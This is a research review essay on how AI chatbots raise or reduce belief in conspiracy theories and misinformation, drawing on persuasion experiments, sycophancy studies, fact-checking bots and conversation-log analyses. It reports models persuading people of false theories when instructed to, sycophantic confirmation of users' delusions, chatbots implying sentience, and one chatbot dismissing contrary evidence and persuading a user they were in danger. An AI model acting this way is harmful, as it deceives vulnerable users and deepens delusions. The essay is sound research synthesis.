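Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as certainty or feeling unique, and that evidence would therefore do little to change believers' minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed at least one theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then talked with the model for about eight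 minutes. The researchers had told the model to change the participant's mind, and it responded to the specific evidence the participant had given. A control group talked to the same model about a neutral topic.

Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, belief had not risen again two months later.

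In the first experiment, though, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. The change was also fairly specific to the theory discussed. Belief in 15 popular theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation, fell by only about 3 points.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran an experiment with 1,290 believers, removing elements of a successful conversation one at a time. These elements included the facts, the politeness, the length of the answers and the apparent neutrality of a machine.

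| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning may also have weakened the effect slightly. Even so, people did not have to think the assistant was neutral to be persuaded by its evidence. This is relevant to followers of conspiracy pages, who may well suspect an assistant of having an agenda.

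In a further experiment with 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation with GPT-5.2, by 11.8 after a single message written for that person, and by 1.4 after a chat about something else. An ordinary answer to one question could therefore provide most of the benefit, if it addresses the person's own reasons for the belief.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, also found that a conversation added little compared with an article. Just before the 2024 American election, they gave registered voters an AI-written rebuttal of election rumours, either as an article or through a chatbot, and gave a control group unrelated material. Each of the 5,432 participants then read two published articles making false claims about either voting by non-citizens or inaccurate voter rolls. Because nobody could avoid the false claims,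 this design separates acceptance from selective exposure unusually well. The rebuttals lowered confidence in the rumours both immediately and after the election, and the article did about as well as the chatbot. However, only a tenth of participants got the article, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either format.

### Which believers moved least

The conversations worked even on people with entrenched beliefs, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand emphasise in their two papers, but on several measures those people changed only about half as much as other participants.

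| Group | Fall in belief relative to control | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for belief in conspiracy theories in general (2024) | 9.1 points | 16.8 for everyone in that experiment |
| Theory of the highest importance to their worldview (2024) | 5.8 points | 16.8 and 12.3 for everyone in the two experiments |
| Theory very or extremely important to them (2026) | 9.8 points | 14.7 for everyone else |
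| Friends and family mostly agree with the theory (2026) | 7.3 points | 13.1 for everyone in that experiment |

These figures are rough. The trend with importance was statistically reliable in 2024 but not in 2026, and the trends with general conspiracy belief and friends' agreement were not reliable. A different analysis in the 2024 paper gives a much larger typical fall for the top 5% in general conspiracy belief, 15.4 points, which is close to the average for everyone. The most conspiratorial participants may therefore have moved about half as far as others or nearly as far, and there were too few of them to tell. The score for general conspiracy belief also counts belief in named theories, so, like some earlier measures, it mixes a general disposition with the beliefs it is supposed to explain.

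How strongly people initially believed the theory was a weaker predictor than how much it mattered to them. Someone may be 95% sure that the moon landings were fake, for example, but not care very much. The relationship with initial belief was U-shaped in 2024 and negligible in 2026.

Trust made a more consistent difference. In 2024, people who trusted institutions more changed their minds more, as did people who trusted AI more. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments and estimates that each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the fall in belief, though belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking also changed their minds more, but they filled in that questionnaire 12 days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

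The result on institutional trust is probably the best indirect evidence about the effect of people's usual sources. Someone who has spent years reading that health agencies lie is likely to trust institutions less, and so to be persuaded less by a correction. Even a correction with half the usual effect would bring that person closer to people who never believed the theory. Among believers, though, committed readers would keep more of the belief than casual readers, and past reading habits would predict belief better after the conversation than before it.

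A rough test of this may already be possible. Before the conversations in *Just the Facts*, participants wrote down what had convinced them, including any sources. Researchers could sort those answers by type of source and check whether people who cited conspiracy sites changed their beliefs less than people who cited, say, a documentary or a personal experience.

### Theories only a few days old

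An assistant can draw on decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the moon landings, but it has very little to go on when an event happened last week. This matters because followers of conspiracy pages probably hear new rumours early. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the same kind of conversation within days of two shootings: the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and the 1,042 in the second already suspected a conspiracy.

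Belief in the theory fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points relative to a control conversation, about half the fall for older theories. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on saying that it was too early to conclude anything. A plain list of the known facts did very little to reduce belief in either experiment. Since a single tailored message worked well in *Just the Facts*, the list probably failed because it didn't address what each person believed, rather than because it lacked conversation.

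Republicans believed the theories more strongly than Democrats, but there was no reliable difference in how much the two groups' beliefs changed. In the Kirk experiment, beliefs changed somewhat more among people who were more convinced at the start. The rating of someone who began at 90 fell by about 5 points more than that of someone who began at 60. There was no such pattern in the Trump experiment.

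The researchers also tested whether one correction made people more sceptical of the next rumour. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a gunman on one of Trump's properties. The odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about this incident were about half as high among participants who had earlier argued with the model as among the others. But when the Kirk participants answered questions about a later attack on a church in Michigan, those who had talked to the model were just as suspicious as the rest. They scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference was barely statistically significant. These results are weak evidence that one such conversation may make people a little harder to persuade of later theories.

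### Assistants told to argue for a theory

In all of these experiments, the model supported the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the model to lie except where the table notes an accuracy rule.

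| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

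On average, the truth had no inherent advantage, though it produced large changes somewhat more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. When the researchers revealed the deception and had a model correct the false claims, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, from researchers who admitted that the first conversation had been misleading, and people might never get one in ordinary life.

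Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less effective at misleading people, partly because in about 15% of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the conversations where it did argue for the theory, belief rose by roughly 8 points. It used mostly true statements, choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the truthful sycophant did in simulations.

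Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory it was asked to promote in only about a fifth of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused to take part in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Researchers gave four leading models the same task, and the average change in belief ranged from a 23-point rise to a 14-point fall, depending on which company had built the model. Newer models have since replaced all four and may rank differently.

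Some participants were easier to sway than others. The researchers added together how far a person's belief would rise after hearing one side and fall after hearing the other, and estimated this total at 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Attitudes to AI were the best predictors. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less, and more educated people moved slightly less. Party, ideology, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference. Trust in AI therefore looks like a willingness to listen to the assistant whichever side it argues, and whether that leads to false beliefs depends on what the assistant says.

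These results don't show how a committed believer would respond. The participants started at about 55 on the 100-point scale because the researchers chose theories people were unsure about. Believers and doubters differ in many ways besides the belief, so including both would have made it harder to compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory. But a comparison of believers and doubters is what is needed here. The researchers measured general conspiracist beliefs, but they don't list them among the characteristics that mattered or among those that didn't.

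Changes in belief also differed from changes in what participants were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against it cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, although private belief rose by as much as 23 points on a separate scale. Counting only public reactions, as the Facebook studies did, would have missed most of the new belief.

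### A fact-checker from one's own side

People may trust an assistant less if it draws on news outlets they dislike. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants learned which outlets a bot would use and could see coloured badges on its citations. In the first study, 412 people used both bots. In the second, 293 people chose one, and most liberals and most conservatives chose the bot whose outlets matched their politics.

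The choice of bot hardly affected how people responded to corrections. When a bot correctly called a headline false, trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, whether the bot was from the person's own political side or the other. Politics made a small difference only for true headlines, where trust rose less if the headline was unwelcome and the bot seemed to belong to the other side.

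The bots' mistakes also affected people's trust in headlines. When a bot wrongly called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.27 in the second. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point. The researchers did not assign these errors at random, so the headlines the bots got wrong may also have been ones that people easily misjudge.

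Because both bots were usually right, picking one over the other cost people very little. At worst, the right-leaning bot correctly labelled 85% of false headlines and the left-leaning bot 90%. If every other verdict had been "true", the average change in trust in a false headline, using the second study's figures, would have been

**right-leaning bot: 0.85 × (−0.85) + 0.15 × 0.27 = −0.68**

**left-leaning bot: 0.90 × (−0.85) + 0.10 × 0.27 = −0.74**

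A bot that was wrong half the time would have lowered trust by only 0.29. The researchers had told both bots to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes wherever possible, which probably kept the right-leaning one accurate. A bot that searched only conspiracy sites would resemble the pages in the Facebook studies much more closely. This evidence suggests that its users would believe much of what it told them.

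It is less clear whether people resist corrections of falsehoods that suit their politics. He and colleagues write that, in the second study, trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader's politics. But as they define the variables, their coefficient means that trust fell less for headlines far from the reader's politics, perhaps because readers already had little trust in those.

### Agreement, certainty and choices

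A sycophantic assistant can support a false claim that the user already believes. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased. The one-sided choice of facts shifted attitudes, while the flattery made the conversations more enjoyable.

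Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal conflicts rather than politics. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect, which suggests that it isn't limited to a few gullible people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reaches the same conclusion.

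Conlon and Schwardmann think the worry about such effects is overstated. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an assistant or to nobody, and then decided. The assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the assistant ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who talked to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the opposite.

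The three papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do, partly because the papers compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that readily told people they were wrong. Suppose that people who talk to nobody rate themselves 5.0 out of 7 for being in the right, people with a flattering assistant 5.2, and people with a critical one 4.2. The two assistant groups then differ by a full point, but flattery accounts for only 0.2 of it. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group who talked to nobody, so they could separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from models deliberately made more agreeable or more disagreeable. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their own assistant more sycophantic, people converged less, but they still didn't move further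 apart than people without an assistant.

The outcomes also differ. An assistant can improve a decision about how much of a portfolio to put in shares by mentioning something the person had overlooked, even if most of what it says is flattering. In a quarrel, the assistant has only one side's account. On abortion or gun control, most people already know the main arguments, and an agreeable assistant mainly adds support. People may also become more certain without their positions hardening. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions even as those decisions moved towards the other side's.

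A conspiracy theory is like an economic task in that the believer may not have heard some of the facts, and like a political attitude in how much it can matter to the person. None of the three teams measured belief in a false factual claim, so it is unclear which similarity is more important.

In one trial in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 1,711 people research issues such as climate change and COVID-19 with GPT-4o. The researchers told some versions of the model to support whatever the user already believed, and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed how much people believed true and false statements, on average, compared with the ordinary model.

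However, the average could easily hide an effect of sycophancy. An assistant that agrees with everyone should strengthen belief in a false statement among people who already believe it and weaken it among those who doubt it. If the two groups are of similar size, these changes cancel out. Batista and Griffiths's model predicts this pattern, with everyone becoming more certain while the average stays the same. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare people who initially believed a statement with those who initially doubted it.

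### Looking things up with an assistant

People ask assistants questions more often than they argue with them about cherished beliefs. In another of the UK trials, 1,147 people researched two political issues using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Doing this research widened the gap between their belief in true statements and their belief in false ones by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect was about the same for chatbots as for search engines.

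The difference between chatbots and search could be larger than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 points would be negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They treat this as support for equality because the interval contains the whole negligible range, but the usual rule requires the interval to fit inside that range. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with one about half as large as the benefit of doing the research. They are still good evidence that chatbots don't leave ordinary users much worse informed than search does.

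Experiments with repeated sessions can show what happens as people get used to an AI assistant's help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether captioned news pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an assistant and judged them again, then judged new ones alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the pictures judged alone was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because participants mistook more fakes for real news.

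The MIT Media Lab researchers interpret this as a sign that people came to depend on the assistant. That may be right, but everyone in the study used it, so there is no comparison group for how accuracy would have changed without it. Participants judged only four new items at the end of each session, and may have been tired or bored by the third. Accuracy at the start of each session, when people were fresh, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The assistant was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had removed in advance the six items it got wrong, so relying on it seldom led people to a wrong answer.

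If the decline is real, it would affect how people judge false claims they meet outside the assistant. Someone who asks an assistant about everything might be well informed on those questions but worse at spotting a fake picture in a feed. People could then come to believe false claims without following unsubstantiated sources.

People found false health information more credible when a chatbot gave it in a more conversational style, in an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant and hadn't gone looking for a dubious source. Each sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and got a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective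 than chemotherapy against cancer.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the answer. A small warning icon did not lower trust by itself. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to see whether evidence supported the claim, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Some of them may have clicked because they already had doubts, in which case the button would help least with people who trusted the answer and saw no reason to check it.

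## Conversation logs and case reports

Logs of real conversations show what a person brings up unprompted, how an assistant answers and sometimes what the person does next. Researchers have found that false beliefs seldom come up in large samples of ordinary use but come up constantly in a few very long logs from people who became deluded. None of these studies recorded what the users read or watched elsewhere, so they cannot directly test whether people's choice of sources predicts whether they believe false claims.

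### What people ask about

Most conversations have nothing to do with disputed claims. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a definition broad enough to include asking how a welfare benefit works. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. A manual check for *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) suggested that about one in 500 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, related to misinformation.

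The mix of messages also changes with events. Zu found that American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump, but found no comparable change among users elsewhere. A log study covering one quiet week could miss the times when people are most likely to bring rumours to an assistant.

On X, by contrast, many people ask Grok to check a claim. *Fact-check?* draws on 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those true. In a sample of these verdicts, Perplexity agreed with 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones, so the nearly even split is probably about right.

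People who question posts are therefore often questioning accurate ones. Someone with a strong conspiracy mentality can err by rejecting a true report as well as by believing a false one. The Facebook studies counted likes on invented stories, so they could not detect when people rejected true reports. The Grok requests can't show how often this happens either, because the record usually ends with Grok's reply. Only 30% of the replies named or linked to a source, so most readers had little to check.

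### How often Claude confirmed a false belief

The largest study of harmful answers comes partly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One of the things they looked for was "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. They graded it on four levels:

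- **None:** Claude gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- **Mild:** Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass, such as a wrong statistic.
- **Moderate:** Claude validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information.
- **Severe:** Claude confirms a delusional belief, for example about a government plot, or supplies fabricated information.

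They also looked for "actualised" distortion, where the user appeared to adopt the false belief or act on it. The potential for distortion roughly corresponds to encountering a claim that the assistant endorses, and actualised distortion to accepting that claim.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In a test, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of the human ratings. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that called everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones.

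Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Actualised distortion, which also occurred in conversations with only moderate potential, appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations in the whole sample. The researchers closely examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If those were all such conversations in the sample, about one in ten showed signs that the user believed something false. The true share is probably higher, because people can believe an answer without saying so.

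Claude most often agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and seldom made up the falsehood itself. In one group of severe conversations, users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The users asked whether they were crazy, took each confirmation as further evidence and then described a larger plot. Most conversations with moderate or severe potential escalated in this way, much as in the simulations of sycophancy.

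These suspicions were often about the person's private life. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt, and the suspected plots tended to involve relatives and colleagues as well as government agencies. Reading about surveillance on Facebook, for example, might make a woman more likely to suspect that her neighbours are watching her, but a list of the pages she follows would not contain that claim.

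The overall rate of 0.076% is also a poor guide to what happens when someone brings a false belief to Claude, because most people don't bring one. About 40% of the conversations were about software. If doubtful claims were as rare on Claude as in WildChat, at one conversation in 500, the number of severe cases would equal 38% of the number of conversations with a doubtful claim. The comparison is rough, because many of the private suspicions would not have counted as misinformation in WildChat, but it shows how much the overall rate depends on what else people use Claude for.

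### Ratings and numbers of people

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. People who have come to believe in a plot usually think Claude was right, unlike those who regret a message and know that something went wrong.

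A company that trained an assistant to maximise such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The evidence for this is incomplete, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the share of potentially harmful answers much.

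At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate as low as 0.076% amounts to 76,000 conversations a day. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, it would amount to 760,000 a week.

The number of people affected could be much smaller, since one person may have many such conversations. If each person had five a day, 76,000 conversations would come from about 15,000 people. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether their cases came from many users or a few. On the web, a small minority of people accounted for most visits to unreliable sites, and a small minority of users may also account for most of these conversations.

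The rates also describe one company's models at the end of 2025. The audits found large differences between assistants, and newer versions of Claude have since replaced the ones in the study.

### Partisan wording in WildChat

*AI Pandering*, whose audit used artificial users with political personas, also examines whether ChatGPT copied the political vocabulary of real users in WildChat conversations. The researchers listed 60 pairs of terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 (entirely liberal wording) to 1 (entirely conservative wording). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political viewpoint.

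Across 7,674 conversations, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher for each one-point increase in the user's score. Adjusting for topic, country and model did not change this relationship. No user with mostly liberal wording got a reply with mostly conservative wording.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT adapts to real users, but weak evidence that it tells them false things. Suppose someone asks whether voter fraud decided an election, and ChatGPT replies that there is no evidence of widespread voter fraud. The answer is correct, but it could count as adopting the user's framing because it repeats a term the researchers associate with conservatives. Repeating a person's words is also an ordinary way to show what an answer refers to.

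The link was stronger, at 0.42, when the researchers compared different conversations by the same user. Many repeat users switched between liberal and conservative wording from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT seems to have responded more to the wording of each conversation than to any stable user identity. A person's usual sources could still affect the answers by shaping the words they use, but someone who borrowed the same phrase for a single question might get much the same reply.

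WildChat is also a poor source of conversations with committed conservatives. Its users agreed to share their logs in return for free access to ChatGPT, and many wanted to test what it would say. The researchers searched several hundred thousand conversations and found 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative. The check covers models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which are now old.

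### Logs from people who became deluded

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some came through journalists and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. Most of the messages they could match to a model came from conversations with GPT-4o.

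The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as "endorses delusion". They then used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message. Human raters checked 20 messages for each code. The table shows how frequent the most common chatbot behaviours were, averaged across the 19 users, and how often the raters agreed when Gemini marked a message as showing the behaviour.

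| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Gemini's examples that raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or affirmed the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raised themes such as awakening or emergent consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
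| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figures for praise and for endorsing delusions are fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance may be far too high, because the raters rejected most of Gemini's examples. If they would reject the same proportion of all its examples, the real share is about 12%.

Moore and colleagues also did not compare these logs with those of ordinary users, and chatbots may affirm people in 65% of messages in everyday conversations too, such as those about planning a holiday. Because they excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, their data can't be used to estimate how often praise leads to delusion.

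It does show how persistent the endorsement could be. In one log, a user who had been discussing whether AI was sentient followed the usual advice to check a belief against outside sources, and brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others were trying to suppress.

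Mehta and colleagues analyzed the same group's logs to examine whether users or chatbots had more influence on the other. Chatbots sent 59,822 messages that endorsed a delusion, and users sent 27,677. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's own earlier messages affected what it wrote for even longer, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

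This order of events doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues note that people have long included radio and television in delusions that they would probably have had anyway. Someone who was becoming ill might have grown more convinced each day whatever the chatbot replied. An experiment could settle this, but it would mean deliberately encouraging a vulnerable person's delusions.

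### Whether these people already followed conspiracy sources

Chandra and colleagues, drawing on reporting by Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times*, describe one of the best-known cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to free his mind. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra and colleagues do not mention what he had previously read or watched, so we can't tell from his case whether he was already interested in conspiracy theories.

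Other people also started with ordinary tasks. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. They had often begun with practical work, then moved to emotional support or a joint project that grew into a sweeping theory. Starting points in Moore and colleagues' logs include a screenplay, career advice and ideas for inventions. The most common themes in those logs were AI sentience and new pseudoscientific theories, each in nine of the 19 logs.

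Widely known conspiracy theories seem to play a small part in reported harms from chatbot use. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians found delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports but conspiracy beliefs in only 17, while 57 described a belief that the AI was conscious. People can become convinced that ChatGPT has awakened, or that they have discovered faster-than-light travel, without having learned it from a conspiracy page.

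The 17 reports are probably an undercount. Conspiracy beliefs appeared in 14% of the accounts from relatives and others but 4% of those from the people themselves, who may not have thought of their beliefs as conspiracy theories. The form for relatives had questions about age, location and the chatbot used, among other things, but none about news or social media, so the reports could omit even years spent on conspiracy forums.

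Mental health may be a better predictor than the sources people read. Morrin and colleagues found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of all reports, but the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, the figure was 55%. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists published cases with each person's known psychiatric history, which ranges from bipolar disorder or an earlier drug-induced psychosis to none reported. It doesn't cover what people read, either.

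These studies are less independent than they look because they all draw on the Human Line Project. The group supplied all of Morrin and colleagues' reports, some of Moore and colleagues' logs, and Chandra and colleagues' figure of almost 300 known cases. Many of the people who gave logs also took part in interviews. The group's members sought help for harm from a chatbot, so someone who calmly came to believe a false claim about vaccines, and who is much more like the conspiracy users in the Facebook studies, would have had little reason to join.

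Even with a full record of what the 19 users had read, researchers would need a comparison group. In the American browsing records from 2020, 26% of people visited at least one untrustworthy site. If five of the 19 users had done so, their rate would have been about the same as the general population's. About ten would need to have done so before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers could ask people who donate their chat logs to donate their earlier browsing history too, and compare it with that of people of similar age and mental health who used chatbots just as heavily without becoming deluded.
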